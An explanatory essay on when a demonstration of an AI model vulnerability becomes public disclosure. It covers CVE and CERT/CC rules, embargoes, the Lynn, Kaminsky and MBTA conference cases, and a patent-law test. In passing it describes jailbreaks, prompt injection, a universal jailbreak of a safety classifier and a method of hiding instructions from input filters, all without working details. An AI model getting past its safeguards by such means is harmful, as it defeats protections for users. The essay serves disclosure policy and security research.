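# When a demonstration of an AI model vulnerability counts as public disclosure

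## Vulnerability disclosure and the meaning of public

A vulnerability is a weakness in a product that lets someone break the product's security policy, for instance by reading another person's files. Vulnerability disclosure is the practice of reporting such weaknesses to whoever can repair the product, to the people who run it, and in most cases to everyone. The practice developed around ordinary software, and researchers now apply it to AI systems, whose weaknesses often take other forms. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to produce what its safeguards should block. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, which the system then follows.

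People who find AI model vulnerabilities often demonstrate them on conference stages, in slides and papers, or in short videos on social media, sometimes before the developer has a fix. If a demonstration makes the vulnerability public, people who promised to keep it confidential may no longer be bound by that promise, and the developer may lose the time it was counting on for repairs. Two bodies have defined "public" precisely enough to judge whether a demonstration qualifies: the CVE Program, which runs the shared international catalogue of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, and the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. Their definitions overlap but are not identical.

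### Finders, developers, coordinators and embargoes

CERT/CC, in *CVD in a Nutshell*, separates the finder, who identifies a vulnerability, from the reporter, who notifies the company responsible for the product. One person often does both. Security writers call that company the vendor or supplier; for an AI system it is the developer. Deployers run the product and, with ordinary software, have to install the fix.

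A coordinator is a third party that helps notify the affected companies, assists with the technical analysis and warns a wide audience. CERT/CC has done this work since 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*. Coordinators also need time. CERT/CC's *Public Awareness* uses Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in computer processors, to show that coordinators who hear of a case late have to rush their advisories and can give wrong advice.

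Coordinated disclosure means telling the developer first and agreeing on when to tell the public. In the meantime, the participants observe an embargo, which CERT/CC's *Embargo Management Process Model* treats as an informal agreement to publish nothing about the vulnerability until a set time. The embargo covers both the working attack and the existence of the weakness, and it binds only those who accept it. Under the terms in CERT/CC's *Negotiating Embargoes*, finders may publish at once if an embargo they proposed is rejected or not answered in time. CERT/CC chose this rule so that a company cannot keep a finder silent by ignoring the proposal. CERT/CC also does not count adding someone to an embargo as publication, provided that person accepts the terms. A private demonstration to fifty engineers is therefore not public disclosure if they have all agreed to stay silent, but a post may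 well be, even if only three strangers can read it.

Sources disagree about how well embargoes hold. Red Hat, the Linux company, limits the details to people essential to the fix, aims to release the fix and details together on an agreed date, and plans for leaks through bug trackers and social media. *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* (jericho.blog, 2026) is more pessimistic. It says a couple of dozen people at a single company may see a report once managers, lawyers and compliance staff join the engineers. It adds that when several companies share a weakness, an outsider can work out what it is once one of them publishes a fix in open-source code. The head count shows how easily a leak could happen, though not how often leaks do, and it is directly relevant to AI attacks that work against several developers' models at once.

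### How coordination replaced secrecy and full disclosure

Readers who contributed recollections to flyingpenguin's *The Beginning Wasn’t Full-Disclosure* say that people traded vulnerabilities in secret for a long time before CERT existed. They recall that CERT made the trade harder and that Bugtraq ended it. Bugtraq was a mailing list that started in 1993 because some people thought CERT was handling disclosure badly, and it made reporting a weakness very easy. These accounts rely on memory, and the participants dispute the dates.

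Full disclosure means publishing all the details of a vulnerability without waiting for a fix. In 2010, John Bambenek described a trade-off between full disclosure and private reporting that still applies. Private reporting keeps the details from most defenders, so they cannot build countermeasures while the developer works on a patch. Full disclosure gives the same details to attackers, but it also pushes developers to act.

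The compromise between the two was first called "responsible disclosure". The finder tells the developer privately, suggests a publication date, and may publish on that date even if the developer has stopped responding. In July 2010 Microsoft's *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) replaced "responsible" with "coordinated", arguing that the continuing dispute with full-disclosure advocates was getting in the way of protecting customers. The change was largely in vocabulary, and a companion post, Microsoft's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010), presents it as a new way of talking about familiar concepts. eWeek's *Microsoft Talks Security Vulnerability Disclosure* reported that Microsoft asked finders to go either to the affected company or to a coordinator who would pass the report on privately. CERT/CC also prefers the newer term. Its *What is Vulnerability Coordination?*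 objects that "responsible" is vague and turns a practical problem into an argument about who is good and who is bad.

Coordinated disclosure has since become the default. According to interface's *Vulnerability Disclosure*, a group of United Nations experts agreed in 2015 on a norm to encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities, and all member states endorsed the group's report. The Open Source Security Foundation's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* recommends coordination for most projects. Householder and Spring (2022), in *A State-Based Model for Multi-Party Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure (MPCVD)*, call coordinated disclosure a "consensus response" to the fact that software has vulnerabilities.

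The consensus does not settle some cases between public and private. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025), a study of research on the security of language technology, discusses one in which a reviewer who works for a software company receives an anonymous manuscript describing a severe vulnerability in that company's product. The manuscript is not public, but the reviewer could easily alert the company, which most needs to know. Doing so would protect users but betray the authors' confidence.

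### What the CVE Program counts as publicly disclosed

Each entry in the CVE catalogue is called a CVE record and has an identifier, the CVE ID. The CVE Program authorises organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities to assign the IDs and publish the records. Many of these authorities are developers that do this for their own products.

The CVE Program's July 2024 glossary, which is in the same collection as its *CVE Numbering Authority Operational Rules* (2025), defines "Publicly Disclosed" as "the state in which non-trivial information about a vulnerability is publicly available". Publishing most advisories, software updates, working exploit code or "other detailed information" is enough to make a vulnerability publicly disclosed.

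The definition does not require that a fix exist, that the developer know about the vulnerability, or that the finder intend to publish it, and it sets no minimum audience. Whether a demonstration qualifies depends almost entirely on the word "non-trivial", which the glossary leaves undefined. If a presenter shows a named assistant misbehaving but explains nothing, an attacker in the audience still learns something useful, that a search for the weakness will succeed. But the glossary's examples all contain more substance than that, which suggests that revealing only the existence of a weakness is not enough. A demonstration that also reveals which feature is weak, or what sort of input triggers the weakness, probably meets the definition.

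The CVE Program's current *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), version 4.2.0, took effect on 25 August 2026. Under these rules, a numbering authority that publicly discloses a CVE ID it assigned should publish the record within 24 hours and must do so within 72 hours. If someone else discloses the ID, the authority should publish within 72 hours of finding out. All these deadlines depend on disclosure of the CVE ID, so a finder who demonstrates an attack on stage without mentioning an ID does not trigger them.

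A developer that is also a numbering authority has less power to block an identifier once a vulnerability has been publicly demonstrated. If the vulnerability is still private and the responsible authority (often the developer itself) decides that no vulnerability exists, the person asking for an ID has to go through a dispute process. If the vulnerability is public and the authority refuses or doesn't respond within 72 hours, the decision passes to a supervising body. That body must decide for itself whether a vulnerability exists and, if it finds one, have another authority assign the ID within a further 72 hours.

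A CVE record also needs at least one public reference that contains information about the specific vulnerability and is online by the time the record appears. The record itself cannot be the only initial disclosure. A talk that left no slides, recording or write-up online could not serve as the reference, however many people attended. The CVE Program requires no particular disclosure policy, and it recommends assigning identifiers whether or not a fix is available.

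Under Rule 4.2.3, numbering authorities must not treat the type of technology, including artificial intelligence and machine learning, as the sole basis for deciding whether to assign an ID. An authority can reject a report about a language model because the reported behaviour is not a vulnerability, but not merely because the product is a language model.

The absence of a CVE record is weak evidence that a vulnerability is still private. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, the US cybersecurity agency CISA told federal agencies in August 2026 that the CVE catalogue is not comprehensive and that the numbering rules exclude some vulnerabilities. When a vulnerability does get a record, the record often comes late. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) traced the order of events in Maven, the main repository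 of Java packages, and compared it with entries in the US National Vulnerability Database, which draws on CVE records. A fix openly labelled as security-related usually made the vulnerability public before the database entry appeared, while a silent fix kept it private until then. In 106 cases the fixed release came only after the entry, so the vulnerability was public while projects that depended on the package had no fixed release to install.

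### Rule 4.1.6 and jailbreaks

Many AI developers screen a model's inputs or outputs with a safety classifier, a separate AI system that blocks harmful ones. A jailbreak that gets a request past such a classifier falls under rule 4.1.6, which recommends against treating the ability to bypass "inherently imperfect detection or exploit mitigation techniques" as a vulnerability. The rule gives two examples of exceptions, which are when the technique is fundamentally ineffective and when one implementation of it contains a specific vulnerability. Antivirus software illustrates the reasoning behind the rule, since scanners are known to miss some malware and a catalogue with an entry for every missed sample would be useless.

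Safety classifiers look like the same kind of tool. *Policy Pulse* (2026) reported in its issue for the week of 3 May that the UK's AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests, which drew forbidden cyber content from OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If classifiers are inherently imperfect detectors, an ordinary jailbreak of one should normally receive no CVE ID. This is an inference from general wording, because the rules mention neither jailbreaks nor safety classifiers, and there are at least three ways to avoid this conclusion.

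A finder who argues that a universal jailbreak shows the classifier to be fundamentally ineffective has a fairly weak case, because a filter that stops most attempts but fails against one method is imperfect, and the rule excludes imperfect filters. A finder has a better case with a coding error that keeps some inputs from reaching the classifier, because that is a vulnerability in the implementation. The developer can also settle the matter: if it determines that its product has a vulnerability, other numbering authorities should agree. If an authority cannot decide after a good-faith effort, then under the rules it should lean towards assigning an ID.

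The previous version of the rules, 4.1.0, was more favorable to finders in one respect. Its example of an exception was a product that "explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern and fails to do so", so a developer's public claims about its classifier could have brought a bypass into the catalogue. The 2026 text drops that example. A finder can still make the old argument, though with less support, because the revision history lists the change as a clarification and both versions use the words "for example".

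Prompt injections qualify as vulnerabilities more clearly than jailbreaks do, because the rules require a security impact, such as an increase in an attacker's access. A jailbreak that makes a chatbot write something forbidden may not give anyone access to anything, whereas an injection that makes an assistant send a user's messages to a stranger damages confidentiality.

Some researchers would prefer a broader category than "vulnerability". *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) argued that the existing disclosure system lacked precedents for machine-learning weaknesses and proposed a parallel process for "flaws", meaning unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope of the design. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, define a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. Jailbreaks fit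 that definition without any argument about detectors. The CVE definition of "Publicly Disclosed" applies only to vulnerabilities, so even a widely publicised jailbreak may fall outside it if it does not count as a vulnerability.

### Six events and the order in which they can happen

CERT/CC approaches publicity by asking what has happened in a case so far. The model that Householder and Spring built has six events, which CERT/CC's *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle* defines along these lines:

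- **Vendor aware (V):** the developer knows of the vulnerability, however it found out.
- **Fix ready (F):** the developer has a fix that it could deploy.
- **Fix deployed (D):** the fix is in place on the vulnerable systems.
- **Public aware (P):** the public knows of the vulnerability, whether from an announcement, a news story, a conference presentation or a comparison of software versions.
- **Exploit public (X):** the method of attack is public in enough detail for others to reproduce it. An exploit that someone keeps private does not count.
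- **Attacks observed (A):** there is evidence that someone has used the vulnerability in attacks.

A capital letter means an event has happened and a lowercase letter means it has not, so a case starts at vfdpxa. CERT/CC's *CVD Case State Model* lists 32 possible states, rather than the 64 that six independent yes-or-no events would give. A developer cannot prepare a fix for a weakness it has never heard of, or deploy a fix it does not have, so V, F and D can form only four combinations instead of eight. The other three events can occur in any combination, which gives 4 × 8 = 32 states.

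The same logic limits the order of events. Six events can occur in 720 orders, but requiring V before F and F before D cuts these to 120. CERT/CC's *Sequences of Events and Possible Histories in CVD* makes two further assumptions. The first is that developers know at least as much as the public, so if the public learns first, V follows immediately. The second is that a public exploit informs the public, so if X comes before P, P follows immediately. These assumptions leave 70 possible histories.

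In the best of these histories, the developer learns of the weakness, prepares a fix and deploys it before the public knows (V, F, D, P, X, A). In the worst, attacks come first and a public exploit second, before the developer knows (A, X, P, V, F, D). CERT/CC gives the worst history an expected frequency of 0.0833 and the best 0.0026. These figures are calculated by assuming that every permitted next event is equally likely, not measured from real cases. They serve as a baseline. If cases turn out well far more often than the baseline predicts, the participants' skill is part of the reason. Real cases also tend to end before all six events occur, because most vulnerabilities never have a published exploit or an observed attack.

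Suppose a finder has reported a prompt injection in an AI assistant and the developer has no fix yet. The case stands at Vfdpxa. At a public conference, the finder shows the assistant leaking a test account's messages but withholds the method. The audience now knows that the vulnerability exists, so P occurs and the case moves to VfdPxa. Nobody in the room can reproduce the attack from what they saw, so X does not occur. If the slides contain enough detail for a competent stranger to repeat the attack, X also occurs and the case moves to VfdPXa. If the finder had not told the developer beforehand, V would occur immediately after P, whether or not the slides included that detail. Attacking only a test account does not seem to trigger A, since there is no victim, though the definition does not address this point.

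| What the finder does | CERT/CC events | "Publicly Disclosed" for CVE? |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the attack to people who have all accepted the embargo | None | No |
| Shows the effect on a public stage, method withheld | P | Arguable |
| Shows it on a public stage and posts slides with a recipe | P and X | Yes, if it counts as a vulnerability |

Publicly demonstrating a vulnerability is enough to end an embargo, even if the method stays secret. Under CERT/CC's *Early Termination* guidance, an embargo ends immediately when information about the vulnerability becomes public, and participants may not propose or accept a new one afterwards. Elsewhere, CERT/CC advises developers that the embargo is then "effectively moot". A finder who shows only the effect therefore frees everyone else in the case to publish, including anyone who knows the method. Withholding the method delays giving attackers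 something they can use, but it does not preserve the embargo.

### What differs for AI systems

With traditional software, the public has to hear of a fix before anyone installs it, which is one of the main arguments for disclosure. But most people use AI models as a service on the developer's own servers, where the developer installs the fix. CERT/CC notes that a fix for this kind of service can be deployed without any public awareness. The CVE rules cover hosted products and provide a special tag for records that concern only those products, but they recommend publication most strongly where a weakness could cause significant harm or requires action by outsiders. A chatbot weakness that the developer has silently repaired may meet neither condition. There are still other reasons to publish, and CERT/CC mentions keeping a history of past flaws and researching their causes. If a model can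 be downloaded, however, copies already on other people's machines remain unfixed until their owners replace them.

**The attack may be ordinary text.** An exploit for conventional software is usually code, and a presenter can show its effect without showing the code. A jailbreak can be a paragraph of English. If it is legible on the screen for ten seconds, someone will photograph it, and a demonstration that should have triggered only P will also have triggered X. Posting a screenshot on social media has the same result. Longpre and colleagues observe that many jailbreaks end up there, "sometimes irresponsibly", and partly blame reporting channels that even experienced AI researchers struggle to find. Some AI attacks are harder to copy because they depend on specially prepared files or a particular chain of tools, so a presenter can more easily show their effect without revealing how to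 reproduce them.

**One attack can work on several developers' models**, in which case researchers call it transferable. Each developer then has its own V, F and D, but P and X are common to all of them. A recipe shown against one company's model is public for every company whose model shares the weakness, including those that nobody has told. Warning them all early takes a lot of work. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and consulted 49 experts. They found that recipients do not by default pass reports on to other groups, so the finder has to file with each developer separately. The forms in those systems range from 7 fields, in one of OpenAI's, to 53, in the one from the research organisation MITRE. Each extra recipient could also leak the report before the embargo ends.

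In some cases there is no obvious list of recipients. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) discussed a CERT/CC notice about a weakness common to a whole class of machine-learning systems. No register showed which products used the affected algorithms, so it was hard to notify particular companies. Academic researchers had known of the weakness for years and would have been puzzled to see it receive an identifier. It was public by any definition, yet engineers and policymakers were saying that information about such flaws was not reaching the people who needed it.

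**A fix may only make the attack less reliable.** A conventional patch can close a vulnerability, but developers often respond to an attack on a model with further training or a better classifier, after which the attack works less often. In August 2026, the security firm Adversa AI published a way of hiding instructions from an assistant's input filters. According to *Policy Pulse*, it had also worked against a mode of Google's Gemini, where success rates had dropped significantly by August, though not to zero. Adversa AI argued that the proper fix was in the ordinary software around the model, so developers can sometimes do more than lower an attack's success rate.

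The risk that remains after a fix depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. If a fix cuts the success rate from one in two to one in fifty, an attacker who makes a hundred independent attempts still has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. The CVE Program counts any change that mitigates a vulnerability as a fix, so the developer can record F (fix ready) and D (fix deployed) and consider the wait over. A finder who then publishes the recipe releases a working attack, even though the finder has followed the best history in CERT/CC's model as far as X (exploit public).

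## Three conference talks from 2005 and 2008

Many of today's expectations about conference talks go back to three disputes over ordinary software and hardware in 2005 and 2008. The talks were planned for Black Hat and DEF CON, two security conferences held in Las Vegas every summer. In each case, someone tried to withhold information, and at least some of it became public anyway.

### Michael Lynn and Cisco's routers, 2005

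Michael Lynn, a researcher at the security company Internet Security Systems (ISS), had found a way to take control of Cisco routers remotely. Routers direct traffic across the internet, and Cisco was the leading manufacturer. Lynn told The Register (2005) that nobody had really thought this was possible, so nobody had looked into defending against it. He was due to present the work at the Black Hat conference on 27 July 2005.

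AP's *Cisco, Security Researcher Settle Dispute* (2005) reported that ISS had approved the talk and that Cisco was going to join Lynn on stage. Late in the week before the conference, both companies changed their minds. ISS withdrew the talk the following Monday, and workers sent by Cisco removed Lynn's slides from the printed proceedings. The Register counted 10 missing pages, while eWeek's *Cisco Suit Settled but Debate Rages* reported about 20. LinuxSecurity's *Should Michael Lynn have kept his mouth shut?* reported that the workers cut pages from 2,300 handbooks and that Cisco later handed out abridged CDs to 2,500 attendees.

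The organisers first told Lynn's audience that he would not discuss the router flaw. He had prepared a substitute talk on internet telephony. Instead, he announced that he had just resigned from ISS, and gave the original presentation.

Lynn demonstrated that he could do what he said, but he left out the exploit code. A week later, his lawyer, Jennifer Granick, described the dispute in *An Insider's View of 'Ciscogate'* (Granick, 2005). She wrote that, according to Lynn, Cisco employees who had checked the material could not build a working attack from it. Granick admits to being partisan, but she also reports that other researchers who saw the talk thought an attacker would need a lot of work to turn the slides into an exploit. In CERT/CC's terms, the talk made the public aware of the vulnerability without making an exploit public.

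A patch already existed when Lynn gave his talk. eWeek's *Lessons to Learn from Cisco vs. Lynn* reported Cisco's statement that router software released since April contained the fix, and Granick writes that Cisco had stopped distributing the vulnerable code. Lynn complained that Cisco had done too little to persuade customers to upgrade or to explain why they should. Cisco published its security advisory, Cisco (2005), on 29 July, two days after the talk. It confirmed that an attacker might be able to run code on a router as well as crash it. The attack worked only from the local network, and only on routers set up for IPv6, a newer version of the internet's addressing system. For many product lines, the advisory listed no fixed version and told owners to move to a different line or contact Cisco's support staff.

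The patch also covered only part of what Lynn presented. Jeff Moss, who ran Black Hat, wrote that November in *Implications of the Lynn Cisco Research, and Moving Forward* (Moss, 2005) that Lynn had exposed weaknesses in the design of Cisco's router software that let an attacker reliably exploit certain classes of vulnerability. The April fix closed one vulnerability but presumably left those design weaknesses in place, which may be why the companies wanted more time even though they had a patch.

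Moss and Cisco disagreed about whether Lynn had disclosed a vulnerability. Moss insisted that Lynn had not disclosed a new one and had only shown how to exploit a known one remotely. But in a statement that CERT/CC (2005) published with its own notice, Cisco wrote that the vulnerability "was disclosed on July 27, 2005 at the Black Hat security conference". Moss does not say who already knew of the vulnerability, and both accounts could be true if few people outside Cisco and ISS did. Cisco's wording is more useful evidence here because it shows a developer dating public disclosure to a talk that contained no recipe and came months after the fix.

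Cisco and ISS sued Lynn and Black Hat within hours of the talk. ISS claimed copyright in the slides. Cisco claimed copyright in the fragments of its code in them, and argued that Lynn had misused its trade secrets. Granick doubted that any court would let a company treat a flaw in a product as a trade secret, but no court had to decide, because the parties settled within 24 hours. Lynn and Black Hat agreed to stop distributing the slides, the video and the code, and a judge turned the agreement into a permanent order. Lynn kept the right to discuss internet security using material he had obtained lawfully.

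The settlement worked on the people who signed it. By November, Cisco and ISS had wiped Black Hat's copies so thoroughly that Moss said he couldn't have broken the order if he tried. But other people had the slides, which were already online in July when Gelman (2005) commented on the case in *Cisco's Efforts to Silence Speech Equal PR disasters*. ISS's lawyers sent letters that got some copies taken down, but *More Lynn/Cisco Information*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier, still linked to more than a dozen others and to a video of the pages being torn out of the proceedings. Removing pages from 2,300 books achieved very little once a single electronic copy was outside the companies' control.

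Moss credits the talk with getting thousands of routers patched. He had an interest in defending it, and nobody can know how many owners would have upgraded otherwise. His claim is still plausible, because Cisco publicly explained the danger in detail only after Lynn had spoken.

### Dan Kaminsky and the DNS flaw, 2008

In 2008, Dan Kaminsky tried to hold back the details of a vulnerability in the Domain Name System (DNS), with the developers' full cooperation. DNS translates a website's name into the numerical address of the computer that hosts it. An attacker could use the flaw to plant false addresses and send people to the wrong site. According to MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet* (2008), Kaminsky found the flaw while looking for a better way to stream video.

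On 8 July 2008 Kaminsky announced that the flaw existed, and Microsoft, Cisco and other companies released patches at the same time. CNET's *Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority v. Anderson et al* (2008) describes the coordinated release. The column carries the name of a lawsuit because Boston's transit agency filed it as an exhibit a month later. Kaminsky planned to explain the flaw at Black Hat on 6 August, which gave network operators 29 days to install the patches. CircleID quoted him as saying that he wanted to pressure companies and internet providers to update without revealing the precise problem to attackers. He also asked other researchers not to speculate in public, but Edge (2008) wrote in *Details of the DNS flaw revealed* that this request "was largely ignored".

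By the CVE Program's definition, the vulnerability was publicly disclosed on 8 July, because the patches alone were enough. Kaminsky was trying to keep the method of attack secret, but the announcement had already revealed a good deal about it.

Anyone who wanted to find the method now knew that there was one to find and that it involved DNS. They could also infer that the problem was probably in the system's shared design and not in one company's code, because so many companies had to patch at once. The patches narrowed the search further, since a change to software shows which part its developers thought was too weak. On 9 July, a day after the announcement, a commenter on *And DJB's $500 is safe for another day* (2008), an online discussion of the news, identified the flaw as "insufficient entropy", meaning that a value that was supposed to be hard for a forger to guess was not random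 enough. The commenter concluded that the line of attack was already public.

This was only partly right. Researchers already knew about that type of weakness, and it did not by itself explain why Kaminsky and the companies were so alarmed. But their alarm was also a hint that someone had found a much better way to exploit it, so researchers knew to look for that. The date of the talk gave them a reason to hurry, because anyone who wanted credit for working out the answer had to publish before 6 August. It also made a public guess seem less harmful, since Kaminsky was going to reveal everything that day anyway.

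Thomas Dullien, a German specialist in taking software apart who wrote as Halvar Flake, published his guess in a few paragraphs on 21 July, 13 days after the announcement. Dark Reading reported that several experts thought he was right and that Kaminsky had called the guess "close". But *Kaminsky's DNS Issue Leaked?* (natron, 2008), posted to a security mailing list the same day as the guess, described Flake's idea as incomplete and mostly a restatement of known problems.

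The missing part came from someone who already knew it. Kaminsky had explained the flaw to a small number of outside experts, including people at the security firm Matasano. According to Bitdefender's *On The Cost of 5 Minutes Of Fame*, he did so to restore his credibility. When a finder withholds details, other specialists may doubt the claim because they cannot check it. The finder then has to tell some of them the details, so more people could leak them.

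After Flake posted, an entry appeared on Matasano's blog confirming that he had worked out the flaw and filling in the details. The company took the entry down and apologised the same day. In the apology, which eWeek reported, Matasano's Thomas Ptacek said the firm had "dropped the ball". natron suspected that Matasano had prepared the text in advance, to publish once somebody else found the answer, and had perhaps released it by accident.

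Copies of the post survived after it was deleted. natron's news reader had automatically saved the text, and eWeek found that a Google search still turned up a copy. The copy in *Reliable DNS Forgery in 2008* (ecopeland, 2008) has remained on a public file server ever since. Bitdefender reported that a working exploit was available in Metasploit, a widely used collection of attack tools, by 23 July, 15 days after the patches and two weeks before the talk.

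Kaminsky still spoke to a packed room on 6 August. Prince (2008), in *DNS Flaw Underscores Danger of Taking Web Security for Granted*, reported from the talk that the consequences went well beyond the forged addresses people had been discussing. But by then, the detail attackers most needed had been public for over two weeks.

The case does not quite prove that a hint is as good as a full disclosure, although it is often told that way. Flake got close using only public information, and he had never agreed to an embargo. But the leak followed within hours, so there is no way to tell how long it would have taken to get from his guess to working code without Matasano's help. It seems safe to say that hints can get a skilled outsider most of the way in about two weeks, and that an insider's confirmation is then very damaging because it shows everyone which of the competing guesses to work on.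 Kaminsky's plan partly worked, since operators who installed the patches promptly had almost two weeks' head start, although Edge notes that the fix had known shortcomings and attackers could still potentially get around it.

### MBTA v. Anderson, 2008

DEF CON opened in the same week as Kaminsky's talk. Three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Zack Anderson, RJ Ryan and Alessandro Chiesa, were going to speak there on Sunday 10 August about the fare system of the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA), which runs Boston's subway. The advertisement for the talk offered free subway rides for life. The students' work had begun as a project for a class taught by the cryptographer Ronald Rivest. Their main finding concerned the CharlieTicket, which has a magnetic stripe. With an inexpensive device, they could rewrite a ticket to hold up to $655.36, according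 to *MBTA Sues Three Students to Stop Speech on Subway Vulnerabilities* (2008) in The Tech, MIT's student newspaper.

The MBTA had found out about the talk by 30 July, after one of its suppliers noticed the description on DEF CON's website. The students had asked Rivest about a week earlier to help them contact the agency, and on 4 August two of them met a transit police detective and an FBI agent. They promised a written report on the weaknesses and said the talk would leave out what other people would need to repeat the attack. They thought this had settled the matter. On the afternoon of Friday 8 August, at about the time they delivered a confidential five-page report, they learned that the MBTA was suing them.

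Judge Douglas Woodlock heard the case the next morning. Granick, who had represented Lynn, appeared for the students on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. She explained that they were withholding one essential detail, how to calculate a ticket's checksum. The checksum was a value calculated from the other data on the ticket, and it was supposed to reveal tampering. The students had worked out the calculation and planned to demonstrate a forged ticket without explaining it, so an attacker who did not know the calculation could not copy them.

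Woodlock was not reassured. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *MBTA v. Anderson, Transcript from Hearing on Aug. 9, 2008* (2008), he asked why drawing attention to the checksum would not show a potential attacker where to concentrate. Kaminsky had run into much the same problem three weeks earlier. Granick replied that people already knew the system was insecure. Woodlock pointed out that there was then little reason to give the talk unless it contained something new, which might help a thief. Her best answer was that researchers routinely apply known methods to a new case, and that the case study is worth publishing even when most of it is familiar.

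Woodlock issued a ten-day temporary order against providing any information that would materially help someone attack the fare system. According to the Digital Media Law Project, the MBTA had also asked him to stop the students from stating publicly that the system's security was compromised. He refused because he considered such statements fair comment. The order therefore allowed the students to reveal that a weakness existed but not to help people exploit it. The students could not tell which of their slides would violate the order, and they cancelled the talk on EFF's advice.

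By then the slides had already gone out. In May, Anderson had accepted DEF CON's standard terms, which allowed the organisers to copy the presentation onto the conference CD, and The Tech reported that every attendee received the CD. The agency's lawyer later told the court that the slides had been publicly available at the conference since Thursday 7 August, two days before the order. The students had not yet given the speech or the demonstration, or released some software tools they had planned to publish with the talk, and the order expressly covered software code. The Dutch journalist Brenno de Winter took over their slot with a talk called "Ticket to Trouble", according to *MBTA v. Anderson*, a page that one of the defendants keeps about the case.

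To support its request for an order stopping the talk, the MBTA had filed the slides and the students' confidential report with the court. It had not asked for the report to be sealed, so the filing made public information about the attack that the students had deliberately left out of the talk. The Tech judged that the two documents together gave enough detail to repeat the attack on CharlieTickets. The newspaper also put the slides on its website, and Dark Reading's *MIT Students Ordered To Withhold Boston's MTA Hack Details* reported further copies elsewhere. The order applied to the students and anyone working with them, so none of these publishers had to take anything down.

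On 11 August the MBTA asked the court to narrow the order by adding the word "non-public", so that it would no longer cover information already in circulation. EFF's reply for the students, *Defendants Anderson, Ryan and Chiesa's Response to Plaintiff's "Motion to Modify Terms"* (2008), argued that most or all of the significant facts they knew were now public, through either DEF CON or the agency's filing. The students also gave the court and the MBTA a 30-page analysis under seal. After studying it, the MBTA accepted that they could forge CharlieTickets, though not the contactless CharlieCard, and asked them to stay silent for five months while it repaired the system.

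Judge George O'Toole, who had taken over the case, refused on 19 August and ended the existing order a few days before it was due to expire. His main reason was the wording of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the only federal law the MBTA relied on. The relevant section covers someone who causes the "transmission" of a program, information, code or command and thereby intentionally damages a protected computer. Woodlock had thought a talk could count as transmission. O'Toole thought the term more likely referred to sending something to a computer, such as a virus, than to giving information to an audience. He also doubted that the MBTA had shown it would lose at least $5,000, as the law required.

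The publicity also counted against the agency. In *MBTA v. Anderson, Transcript from Hearing on August 19, 2008* (U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts, 2008), O'Toole remarks that attention to the case may have changed the likelihood of harm since the days before the talk. An order could prevent less once so much was known. He did not rule on whether the students had a constitutional right to give their talk, because he could decide the request without doing so. He described his reading of the law as likely rather than final.

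Kaminsky told The Tech that the students could have disclosed the problem more gracefully and that the MBTA should have asked them for more time before going to court. Suppressing a talk, he said, "just highlights the speech you're trying to suppress". Phil Zimmermann, another security expert, told the newspaper that people who found flaws traditionally gave at least a month's notice for software and usually longer for hardware, which takes more time to repair. The students had reached the MBTA only ten days before their talk, although they had submitted it to DEF CON in mid-May.

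The Lynn and MBTA cases both support Kaminsky's point about suppression, but they are a biased sample because nobody writes about it when a company persuades a speaker to withdraw quietly. Granick told the Los Angeles Times (2005) that disputes like Lynn's went to court perhaps once or twice a year, and there is no count of those settled privately. The two cases do show that a lawsuit is a poor way to recover slides that other people already have. Material that the finders had never shared was much safer. Lynn's exploit code did not come out with his slides, and the MIT students never posted online the software they had written to analyse and copy fare cards.

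By late December 2008 the MBTA and the students had settled the lawsuit, and the students were working with the agency to secure its fare system.

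## Two legal tests for whether a talk or slide is published

Patent law and export control both treat information differently once it is public, so courts and officials have had to decide when a conference presentation makes information public. Neither body of law governs vulnerability disclosure, but they are a useful comparison because they address details that the CVE Program and CERT/CC leave open, such as how long a slide stayed on the screen and whether the audience could take notes.

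### The Klopfenstein case

Under US patent law in 2004, inventors lost the right to a patent if a "printed publication" had described the invention more than a year before they applied. The rule stops people from using a patent to take back what the public already has. In *In Re Carol F. Klopfenstein and John L. Brent, Jr* (2004), the Federal Circuit, the US appeals court for patent cases, considered whether slides pasted on a board were a printed publication.

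Food scientists already knew that soy fibre lowers cholesterol more effectively after extrusion, which forces it through a machine. Klopfenstein and Brent found that extruding it twice works better still. In October 1998 they and a colleague displayed 14 printed slides on poster boards for two and a half days at a meeting of cereal chemists. The next month they showed the slides again, for less than a day, at Kansas State University. They handed out no copies and put up no notice against copying, and no library or database listed the slides. Klopfenstein and Brent applied for a patent in October 2000. Both sides in the patent dispute agreed that the slides had disclosed the whole invention.

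The court asked whether the slides had been "publicly accessible", rejecting the inventors' argument that a document is published only if someone distributes copies or indexes it. It gave the example of a billboard aimed at specialists, which would be accessible after standing for months even if nobody had copied or catalogued it. For a temporary display with no copies and no index, the court weighed four factors.

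The court considered how long the slides were displayed. They were up for about three days in total, which gave viewers plenty of time to absorb them. The court said a more fleeting display would be less likely to count as publication. It also considered the expertise of the audience, cereal chemists who could tell which part was new and were likely to remember it.

The third factor was whether the inventors could reasonably expect nobody to copy the slides. A confidentiality agreement, a professional custom against copying or "even a simple disclaimer" would have supported that expectation. The court was reluctant to penalise inventors who had such protection, because it wanted them to keep presenting their work at academic meetings. Klopfenstein and Brent had none, and anyone could take notes or photograph the boards.

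The last factor was how easily a viewer could copy the material. Eight slides contained bullet points, with no more than three on each, and most of them repeated what the field already knew, so a viewer had to copy only a few slides to have the invention. Similarly, if a jailbreak adds one sentence to a well-known technique, an expert may need to remember only that sentence.

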